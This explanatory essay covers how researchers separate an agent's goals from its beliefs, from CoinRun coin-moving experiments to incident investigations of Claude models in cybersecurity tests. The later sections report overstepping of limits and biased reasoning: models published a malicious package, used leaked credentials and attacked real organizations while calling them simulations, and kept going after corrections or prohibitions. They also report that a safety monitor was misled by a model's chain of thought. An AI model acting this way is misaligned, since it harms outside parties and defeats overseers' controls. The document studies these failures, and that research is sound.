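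The 0.536 alone would also fit an agent that was confused by the edited maze and picked an arm at random. The floor runs rule this out, because agent A followed the floor about 99% of the time. Déletang and colleagues point out that finding the real cause of an agent's behavior is often much harder than showing that the intended cause has no effect. They had guessed that the cause was the floor, and a richer environment would have many more possible causes.

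### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the 10 points for reaching it were the only reward. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

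The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. Their slides give the example of an agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. We can't infer an agent's goal from its behavior if it can no longer make out the level.

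The counts of deaths and stalls come from levels where the coin was usually at the end, while the count of missed coins comes from levels where it was in a random place. The death count therefore shows how well the agents could still play the familiar game, but it doesn't directly measure how often they died because the coin was moved.

In a much simpler setting, Langosco and colleagues put a number on the distinction. They generated routes across a 20 × 20 grid to imitate each kind of failure, and compared how probable each route was under two assumptions:

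- The traveler is heading for some particular square. The probability is an average over all the squares that it could be heading for.
- The traveler has no destination and follows a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it.

The probability that the traveler had a destination was 0.9999 for routes that led straight to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for routes that wandered at random until they hit a memorized path. This calculation works on a small grid because one can list every possible destination. Langosco and colleagues concede that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and for CoinRun they counted outcomes instead.

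When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin far less often at test, and raising that share helped further. These were newly trained agents, but they show that a network of this kind can learn to spot a coin anywhere in a level and reach it. A general lack of skill is therefore an unlikely explanation for the original result.

### How many coins does an agent collect by accident?

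An agent that runs from one end of a level to the other will hit some coins by chance. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see, which is the rate we should expect from an agent with no interest in coins. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so they may have been somewhat drawn to it.

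Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that the coin hardly attracted the agents. They trained ten agents from different random starting points and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The agents earned nearly the same rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible. This is a very good control because the agent, its skills and the level stay the same and only the coin's visibility changes.

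Shah and colleagues' agents also had a memory, unlike those of Langosco and colleagues, which chose each move from a single image. An agent without memory could lose track of a coin as soon as it scrolled off the screen. The agents with memory ignored the coin too, so forgetting probably doesn't explain why they ignored it. Shah and colleagues also fixed the problem by varying the coin's position in training. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins throughout the level, even in places where they had never seen one.

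Accidental coin pickups made a later comparison harder to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that moved right and randomly varied between running, jumping and ducking got the coin in 55.50%. Over that many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be luck, but it may not mean that the agent wanted the coin, even a little.

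But the trained agent is also better at staying alive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any character picks up 70% of the coins it passes. If the random mover survives long enough to pass 79% of the coins and the trained agent 85%, they will collect about 55% and 60%, even if neither is pursuing coins. Armstrong and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

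They then looked at what the agent did when it missed the coin. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. The coin was within reach, because an agent they had designed to work out the intended goal turned back in the same situation and took it. Even that agent got only 71.70% of coins overall, about 16 points more than an agent that collects them by accident. A gap of three or four points on this measure is therefore hard to interpret without watching the runs.

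The baselines are also not interchangeable. The random mover differs from the trained agent in both its skills and its interest in coins, whereas an invisible coin changes only what the agent can see. (The scores of Armstrong and colleagues also can't be compared directly with those from 2022, which used a different baseline.)

### Corners, colors and keys

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse searched a maze for cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved it, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

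This result is harder to explain as a habit than the one from CoinRun, because every maze is new and getting to the corner may require turns in any direction, so a fixed sequence of moves would not work. Langosco and colleagues also let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, and made the region larger step by step. The mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

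Some placements of the cheese are useless as tests. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, who use a similar maze, define which ones. Write V_cheese(π) for the average score of a policy π in a given maze if reaching the cheese earns the reward, and V_corner(π) for its score if reaching the corner does. The maze cannot tell the two goals apart if

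argmax V_corner(π) ⊆ argmax V_cheese(π)

which means that every policy that is best at reaching the corner is also best at reaching the cheese. This is obviously true when the cheese is in the corner. It is also true when the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, since the mouse runs into it either way. An experimenter should put the cheese somewhere that a mouse bound for the corner has no reason to visit.

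The same definition helps explain why agents learn the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only a fraction α of the training mazes distinguish the two goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training only gets within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with a mouse that pursues the corner. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. In CoinRun, an α of about 2% was enough to make a large difference.

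The target can also be an object rather than a place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line at random positions in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. They left out runs in which the agent could reach the gem only by passing through the red line, since touching the line there would not show a preference.

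*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found in a much larger experiment that shape generally mattered more to agents than color, the opposite of the earlier result. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses and black rings in small mazes, some with a single goal and others with two goals in sequence. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Among the features agents had trained on, the cross shape attracted them most strongly and black most weakly. The two studies used different objects and training, so the feature an agent follows has to be measured each time.

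Brown and Young also recorded how often the agent reached neither object within 200 steps. An agent that is stuck half the time may still appear to have a clear preference if we count only the runs in which it reached an object. To check that the choices were consistent, they gave each object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The scores predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of these pairs. An agent that was merely confused by unfamiliar objects would have been much less predictable. Many agents trained on two goals in a row continued to value features of the first, so an agent may be pursuing something from an earlier stage of training that the experimenter has forgotten.

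Changing quantities can also separate goals. In a game called Keys and Chests, an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The language-model agent in Arghal and colleagues' grids likewise picked up a useless key.

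Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of the keys it already had. That looks more like a false belief than a strange goal. A single edit can evidently reveal both a false belief and a strange goal in the same agent.

Shah and colleagues tested whether an agent had learned a task or had learned to follow a partner who knew how to do it. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an unknown order, and during training it often had a partner that visited them in the right order. When they replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed it anyway and was penalized repeatedly, although it could see its past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The comparison shows that following the wrong partner took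 skill.

Shah and colleagues also tried the design on Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt had ten worked examples, each with questions to a user about two unknown numbers before the expression was evaluated. In these examples, asking a question and getting missing information always went together. When the researchers gave Gopher an expression with no unknowns, 6 + 2, it still produced the question "What's 6?" before answering.

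### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Researchers have recently moved targets for much larger agents. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. But LIBERO's test scenes are almost the same as its training scenes.

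In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved, replaced and removed objects in the scenes. Two models, OpenVLA and π0, dropped to zero success when an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and a stronger model, π0.5, did so at around 0.4 units. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm closed on empty air. The arm also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was gibberish. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized movements and do not understand the task.

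More careful edits suggest that a robot arm that reaches for a target's old place isn't always replaying a memorized movement. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) shifted the target by 10 cm, and π0.5 followed it. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm often went to the old place and took the wrong object. They then swapped the objects and also shifted the one now in the target's old place. In all nine of these trials, the arm tracked the wrong object to its shifted position. A memorized movement would have missed, so the model was using its camera. Across 381 trials with various edits, 69% of runs followed a behavior from training and only 4% broke down into incoherent movement, so the arm usually still moved competently when it failed.

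The arm may be returning to the old place because the scene looks familiar, or because the instruction is tied to that place. Swapping objects can't separate these explanations, and it made all six models tested look alike. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a second edit, which left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. Three models largely ignored the new request and went to the place that belonged to the scene's original task. The other three, π0 and two relatives, usually went to the place where the newly requested object had been during training.

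Zhang and colleagues then examined the models' internals to check whether they had located the moved object. They found little sign of this in π0, whose attention did not follow the object to its new position when the model processed the object's name. In π0.5 the attention did follow the object, but the arm reached it in only 42 of 200 runs. The grid-world agent behaved similarly when it correctly reported a wall and then walked into it.

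Attention is weak evidence by itself, so they also blocked parts of the network. On a stricter count, blocking the instruction's route to the arm through the image reduced correct reaches from 29 to 0, while blocking its direct route to the arm raised them from 29 to 64. The model seems to have located the object and used that information, but a stronger association with the old place usually overrode it. Moving the object had only raised the question of whether the model had located it, and the answer came from changing the agent rather than its environment.

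At least one recent model passes this test. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a robot model that works from a list of the objects it has detected and their positions. It succeeded in 96.5% of runs on a set of LIBERO tasks with swapped objects, the same rate as in the original layouts. When its developers shuffled the positions in the list, success in the swapped scenes fell to 3%. The arm went to the position listed for the object, as we would expect from an agent that pursues the object but has been misinformed about where it is.

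### What the moved coin leaves open

An agent that wanted the coin, recognized it and could get to it would have gone to it. The CoinRun result shows that at least one of these conditions usually failed. Together with the invisible-coin result, it shows that seeing the coin had little effect on where the agent went. At least three explanations remain. The agent may want to reach the wall, it may have a habit of moving right, or it may want the coin but fail to recognize it in an unfamiliar place.

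Langosco and colleagues tested the first of these. Their agents have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. Judging by the critic alone, someone would have concluded that the agent wanted to be at the wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. All 114 times the character reached it, it ran straight through and kept going right.

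This is strong evidence against the wall being the target, but a habit of moving right and a wish to get as far right as possible would both carry the character through. Other edits could separate these remaining explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts. Only the first edit was used in a published CoinRun experiment described here.

| Explanation | Permeable end wall | Way right blocked, with a detour that starts to the left | Copy of the end wall on a side platform, with a coin beside it in half the levels |
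|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to reach the wall | Stops at the wall or comes back | Takes the detour | Goes to the copy, coin or no coin |
| It wants to get as far right as possible | Runs through | Takes the detour | Ignores the copy |
| It has a habit of moving right | Runs through | Pushes against the barrier | Ignores the copy |
| It wants the coin but recognizes it only beside a wall | Stays near the wall, where it expects the coin | Takes the detour | Goes to the copy only if the coin is there |

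The detour needs a check on skill, because an agent that has rarely had to go left may not know how, and would push against the barrier whatever its goal. One could test an agent trained on randomly placed coins in the same level, with a coin beyond the barrier. If that agent can't find the way round either, the level is too hard to be informative.

Failed recognition is the hardest of these explanations to classify, and researchers disagree about what to call it. If an agent fails to recognize a moved coin and competently goes to the wrong place, Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues use that term only if the agent is also capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. If the agent would have to learn from scratch what a coin looks like away from the wall, they would call it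 a failure of capability. Under the definitions used here, an agent that wants the coin but overlooks it has a false belief about where the coin is.

An experimenter could also move the coin away from the wall a little at a time. If recognition depends on the surroundings, the agent should still collect a coin that is slightly out of place, but start to miss it once it is far enough from the wall. It would be best to keep the coin just off the agent's usual route, so that the agent doesn't pick it up by accident.

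### Confounds and cost

Even in a carefully designed test, a model can reach for the moved object by accident. Zhang and colleagues first counted 42 reaches to the moved object, but in two of their five tasks the object had landed in a place that the model associated with another task. Excluding those cases left 29, so about a third of the apparent successes might have come from the shortcut they were investigating.

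Moving a target also produces a scene unlike any in training, so the agent may fail because the scene is unfamiliar, which would look like a lack of interest in the target. Researchers can check for this by moving something irrelevant by the same amount, and by scoring the same runs against the goal they suspect the agent has. A mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner in every edited maze is evidently not confused by the edits. The opposite problem occurs when the agent can hardly see that anything has moved. Chen and colleagues encountered this when they trained a robot model on mirrored scenes. Mirroring front to back changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

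The design also requires an editable environment. Editing is easy in a game whose code is public, and for a language-model agent it may only require changing who receives an email. It takes longer in a real room, where a person has to set out the objects again for every trial.

Running an edited test usually takes much less time than training other agents for comparison. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on a V100, a graphics processor from 2017, so training ten agents with different proportions of randomly placed coins would take about 300 hours. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in all. Training robots may mostly take up people's time. Chen and colleagues used 400 demonstrations for each of their main models on a physical arm. Varying the layouts in those demonstrations raised success at unfamiliar positions from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials, which showed that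 the arm could do the task. Making the coin invisible requires no second agent, so researchers can use this test even if they don't have the resources to retrain one.

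## Giving the agent facts about its situation

After a target moves, an experimenter may be unsure whether the agent knows its new location. The experimenter can then tell the agent where the target is. If a false belief caused the agent's behavior, it should change course once it learns the truth, whereas an agent with another goal should carry on.

An agent that hasn't learned the truth will also carry on as before, like the delivery robot that never received the message about dock A. So the experimenter needs to check what the agent believes after the edit (a manipulation check).

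| | The agent's action changes | The agent's action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Its belief changes | A false belief probably caused the behavior | Something else, such as a goal, a habit or a lack of skill, probably caused it |
| Its belief stays the same | The edit worked in some other way, perhaps as an instruction | The experiment shows nothing about the cause |

### Agents that overlook what they have just seen

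In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) measured both belief and success in language-model agents that do simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text world. These agents often ignored what they had just observed. In the paper's example, an agent sees a knife on a table, reasons that it still needs to find one, and goes off to search. The researchers collected 100 such cases from agents trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning.

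To measure a belief, they added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key was in the box. They then compared the scores, ℓ, that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer:

β = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

Here h is the history, q is the question and ∅ means the model sees no history. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general tendency to answer yes or no to that question. Suppose a model scores "yes" 1 point above "no" after reading the history, but 3 points above "no" when it sees the question alone. Then β = 1 − 3 = −2, so the history has pushed the model towards "no". If the key is in the box, the model has a false belief.

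The agents had no firm belief about the relevant fact until they acted. After choosing an action but before seeing its result, they formed a strong, false expectation. Seeing the result weakened this expectation only slightly.

Wang and colleagues then added a description of the true state of the world to the end of each history. The belief scores changed from wrong to right for both kinds of agent, and the agents succeeded much more often than in the same cases without it. This result belongs in the top left of the table. The agents evidently had the skill to do many of these tasks and were pursuing the intended outcome.

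A full description of the world may make the task easier, for instance by sparing the agent a search, which could account for part of the improvement. The belief question may also be too easy because the preceding sentence gives the answer. A useful control would be to repeat only the observation that the agent overlooked. The agent in the example had already seen the knife, so if repeating the observation worked as well as the full description, the agent would have needed a reminder more than new information.

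### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applies the method in a much harder setting, the investigation of several accidents. It examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

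- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly described the internet it had reached as a simulation.
- An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. It considered at length whether the internet was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated organization's system. It later recognized the name of a real company and stopped.
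- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. This happened in four separate runs, and the model recognized that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so was broken, and it went on to break into someone else's system.

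Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly by what the models believed. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, before it had found the fourth case. The report noted that the models had read that they had no internet access and so had taken real systems to be part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

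If that was right, the models should have stopped once they learned that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 did not fit this well, because it carried on after recognizing that a company was real. Anthropic still needed to find out what the other models would have done with better information.

The researchers used resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what came before. They edited the evidence the model saw, let it continue many times, and used another language model to grade whether the original model still took the harmful action. When a rerun lasted several turns, a Claude model simulated the computers' responses.

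### Hints and plain statements

For Mythos 5, Anthropic chose two early points in the transcript. At action 58 the model was exploring which systems it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The researchers added technical details, such as security certificates, that made the internet look more real or more fake, and ran the model for five turns.

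At action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with signs of a real internet, compared with about 11% without them. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs either way. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, depending on the condition, and the edits had no significant effect.

Suppose, as a simple belief explanation, that Mythos 5 acted only in runs where it voiced no suspicion that the target was real. At baseline, such runs made up 89% of the total, and it acted in 45% of all runs, so it would have acted in about half of the runs without suspicion. With the signs of realism, only 12% of runs were without suspicion, so the action rate should have fallen to about 0.5 × 12% = 6%.

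It hardly changed, so suspicion alone did not stop the model. But the model could write that a target might be real without believing that it was. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 at the end of such runs whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of its answers after signs of realism, compared with 10% at baseline and 3% after signs of fakery. These figures combine both points in the transcript, and the margins of error for the 17% and 10% figures overlap.

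The two manipulation checks therefore disagree. The edit greatly changed what the model thought possible, judging by its chain of thought, but changed this very little judging by its answers. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter Mythos 5. This is probably true of a vague awareness, but the experiment doesn't show what the model would have done if the hints had convinced it.

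The researchers came closer to answering that with a more direct edit, adding a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, and in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. A model that did not care whether its targets were real would have had little reason to do this.

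The internal research model's results were similar. The researchers restarted it from the point where it had originally recognized a real company and backed off. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck. When they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, or made other identifying details look fake, it never backed off.

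They then edited the model's chain of thought. The model backed off in 100% of reruns when its reasoning began by stating that the situation was real, in none when it began by stating that the internet was simulated, and in 14% when the opening was neutral. The neutral opening is the right baseline because it shows how much of the effect could come merely from editing the model's reasoning.

An opening placed in the model's reasoning also has a stronger effect than a fact placed in its environment. The model has to interpret a certificate or a company name, but it may treat a sentence in its chain of thought as a conclusion it has already reached. The model would stop if it accepted that the target was real, as the 100% figure shows, but the evidence led it to act on that conclusion only 5.5% of the time.

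Despite the low rate, the model might eventually have stopped if it had been given more actions. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945^10) and a 94% chance within 500. But Anthropic points out that the decisions may be correlated. A model that has explained away one company name may explain away the next for the same reason, and could continue for much longer.

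### A false belief about permission

Opus 4.7 needed different facts. When Anthropic asked it whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorized to access the system. It thought the most likely explanation was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organizers of the exercise.

The researchers therefore tried two kinds of edit. The first added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years. The second addressed permission, with either a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted or a stronger note in the user's turn.

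| What the researchers added | Only read pages or user data | Altered data, scanned the system or tried to get past its controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Record of a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Notice that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Note from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The business record made no real difference, but Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, so the record could hardly change its belief. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was indifferent to the truth. The facts about permission had a large effect, which fits a model that wanted to stay within the limits of the exercise but was wrong about what they were.

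This reading has a weakness, because a notice that access is not permitted is both a fact and an order, and Opus 4.7 may have stopped because of either. The note from the user is even closer to an order. A message from the organizers to someone else, mentioning that they had no arrangement with any real company, might have given the agent the fact without the order.

Even if the belief explanation is right, it does not excuse the model. In reruns of key moments, Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time. But when the researchers asked it who had granted permission, and whether this covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, so it could evidently find the right answer when prompted.

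### From mistaken belief to biased reasoning

By September 9, Anthropic had changed its verdict and attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

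As part of the evidence, the researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without the rest of the transcript and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not commented on the question for the other 27%.

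A lack of skill probably didn't cause the false belief, since Mythos 5 could usually recognize the evidence when shown it in isolation. But the gap between 1% and 79% overstates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question while the original model was busy with something else. The comparison is fairer for the research model, because Anthropic looked only at the period when that model was considering whether the internet was real. The research model judged 31% of the evidence to be a sign that it was, while separate copies judged 66% of the same evidence that way.

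The models also had an innocent reason to be skeptical. They had read that they had no internet access, while the copies judged each output without that background. Suppose an agent starts 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely to come from a real internet as from a simulated one. After ten independent pieces, the odds in favor of a real internet would be (1/99) × 2^10, or about 10 to 1.

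Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so it had time to collect far more than ten pieces of evidence. These were not fully independent, however, since one very good simulation could have produced them all. The misleading prompt can reasonably explain why the model was slow to revise its belief, but it doesn't explain well why the model became more confident as the run went on.

The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publishing the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to almost zero, although the model kept encountering real services.

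Mistaking the cause can also weaken other safeguards. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reads transcripts for signs of dangerous behavior, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's chain of thought, and about 50% when the researchers removed the chain of thought. The model's talk of a simulation had apparently misled the monitor too.

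### A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a related test after an incident of their own. Here the internet access was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software developer's project and described the people it was targeting as "personas".

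Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work. Agents routinely write such summaries when their transcripts become too long. The researchers inserted up to 16 corrections into the summary, all suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. One noted that the developer's account was older than the exercise, and another that an attack would affect real people. The researchers tested nine levels, from no corrections to all 16, with 25 runs of up to 50 turns at each level.

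After about four corrections, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its rate of attack did not fall, and even with all 16 corrections it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly prohibited any attack, the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's belief changed at first while its action did not, but the change in belief did not last. When Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their questions after every turn of the runs with all 16 corrections, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the developer was simulated. Another model judged the results of Mythos 5's actions to be evidence against a connection with the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for it in only one. Mythos 5 had therefore gone back to its old answer without good new evidence. The result of a manipulation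 check at the start of a run may no longer hold when the agent acts, so experimenters should repeat the check during the run.

The wording of the check also affects the result. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

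Sixteen corrections failed in AISI's test, whereas a single line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic placed its line in the latest tool output, just before the model committed to its plan, and observed the model for five turns. In AISI's test, the corrections were scattered through a long summary, the model had already taken steps against the developer, and it had up to 50 turns in which to persuade itself to disregard them. Any of these differences could explain the results. To find out which, someone would have to put the same sentence in both places and vary how much the model had already done.

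AISI's experiments are a valuable check on Anthropic's, but the two groups shared findings as they worked. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent AI evaluator, for an investigation with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not seem to have published its findings on these incidents yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is also a METR assessment, but it covers Anthropic's internal risk report for August and is based only on that report, without the access that the incident investigation provides.

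### Why Mythos 5 kept going

Perhaps Mythos 5 understood the risk well enough but was driven more strongly to finish the task than to avoid the risk. The unchanged attacks in AISI's runs support this explanation, and so do the model's responses to questioning by Anthropic. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

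The main evidence against an overwhelming drive to finish comes from the research model. Anthropic edited its instructions to say that if the environment had failed, it could end the task with a command, without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it found its target gone, it gave up within four turns in every run. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it was wondering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs.

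An agent that wanted the secret above all else would not have given up so easily. But the new instructions also made quitting an acceptable way to complete the job, so they changed both what the agent could do and what it thought its task was. It may have persisted earlier partly because it had no permitted way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to quit eight times, fits this account well. However, Anthropic reports the experiment only for the research model, and Mythos 5 might have behaved differently.

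A more worrying possibility is that Mythos 5 never really believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. The researchers also used tools that translate a model's activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, these tools showed signs that it was representing the environment as real.

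Neither finding is strong. In most of the private answers, the model still denied any harm, and describing a note as private may suggest to the model that it has something to confess. The translation tools sometimes produce fabricated details, and Anthropic treats their output as only weak evidence.

The effect of the plain statement is also hard to explain if the model secretly knew the host was real and didn't mind. Such a model would have learned nothing from the statement and should have carried on. The statement might still have changed its behavior by taking away its excuse, or by seeming like a warning from someone who was watching. The experiment can't rule out these explanations, but both require the model to care about appearances, and Anthropic otherwise found little sign of that. It reports no attempt by any of the models to conceal evidence of their actions.

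The third explanation is momentum, where each step makes the next one more likely. To test it, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When Mythos 5 read the reminder just before its next action, it stopped in 90% of runs. The rate fell to 55% with one turn of its own activity in between, 45% with two and 40% with three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic observed the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

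The reminder clearly became less effective, for at least two possible reasons. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity overrode it, but the model may instead give less weight to older text, whoever wrote it. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by putting three turns of unrelated tool output between the reminder and the action. If the model then stopped nearly 90% of the time, its own activity would be the cause.

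Momentum can't be the whole story either. At action 58, Mythos 5 had not yet done anything harmful that it needed to justify, and signs of a real internet still had no significant effect on its actions. (Exploring a network is also less obviously wrong than publishing malware, so a well-meaning agent might have carried on at that point too.)

A belief of convenience, like the one the model Kimi K2 Thinking seemed to have about type errors, would explain most of these results. Mythos 5 appears to have been trying to finish the exercise without attacking real targets, and believing it was in a simulation let it do both. It could hold that belief when the evidence was vague, but not when it had recently been told the facts plainly. Momentum would then help explain why the belief came back in AISI's longer runs. In this case the goal helps produce the belief, so correcting the belief once doesn't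 fix it permanently.

The most direct test of this idea would be to show Mythos 5 the same certificates and company names in a task it could complete without touching those systems. If it then recognized them as real much more often, its earlier interpretation would have depended on what it had to gain. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* does not report this test. Its comparison with isolated outputs is similar, but it removed the agent's entire history along with its motive.

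### Problems with supplied facts, and what the tests cost

When experimenters resample a run and tell the model that its target is real, they are often telling it something false, because the rerun takes place in a simulation. A model that notices this will keep attacking and appear not to care about real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main incident analysis because it suspected a simulation too often. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of those runs whether its tool results were simulated, so this suspicion probably does not explain its behavior.

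A model restarted partway through a transcript also has everything before that point in its context. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misbehavior in its reruns may be a continuation of what the model had already done. Researchers can address this by restarting from several points, including some before the first questionable action, or by running the task from the beginning, as Anthropic did in separate simulated replications.

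When another model continues a transcript, its behavior depends heavily on the starting point. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every rerun, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. But in another transcript, at the point where the research model began to attack its target's neighbors, Opus 5 almost never declined.

Correcting a fact can change more than the agent's belief about that fact. AISI's corrections included statements that the developer was out of scope, which are close to instructions, and others that removed details Mythos 5 had used as evidence. The researchers varied the number of corrections and averaged over random selections, which let them show that no small group of corrections was enough to stop the attack. The design is less suited to showing how each correction affected the model's beliefs. Testing that would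 require adding corrections one at a time and comparing each with a true but irrelevant statement of similar length.

None of these tests requires retraining, and short ones can take little compute. Five turns are less than 0.3% of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, although the model also has to process the earlier text. AISI's approach was more demanding because it used 225 runs for each of ten models, or 2,250 in all. Each of Anthropic's original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so repeating whole incidents that many times would have taken far longer.

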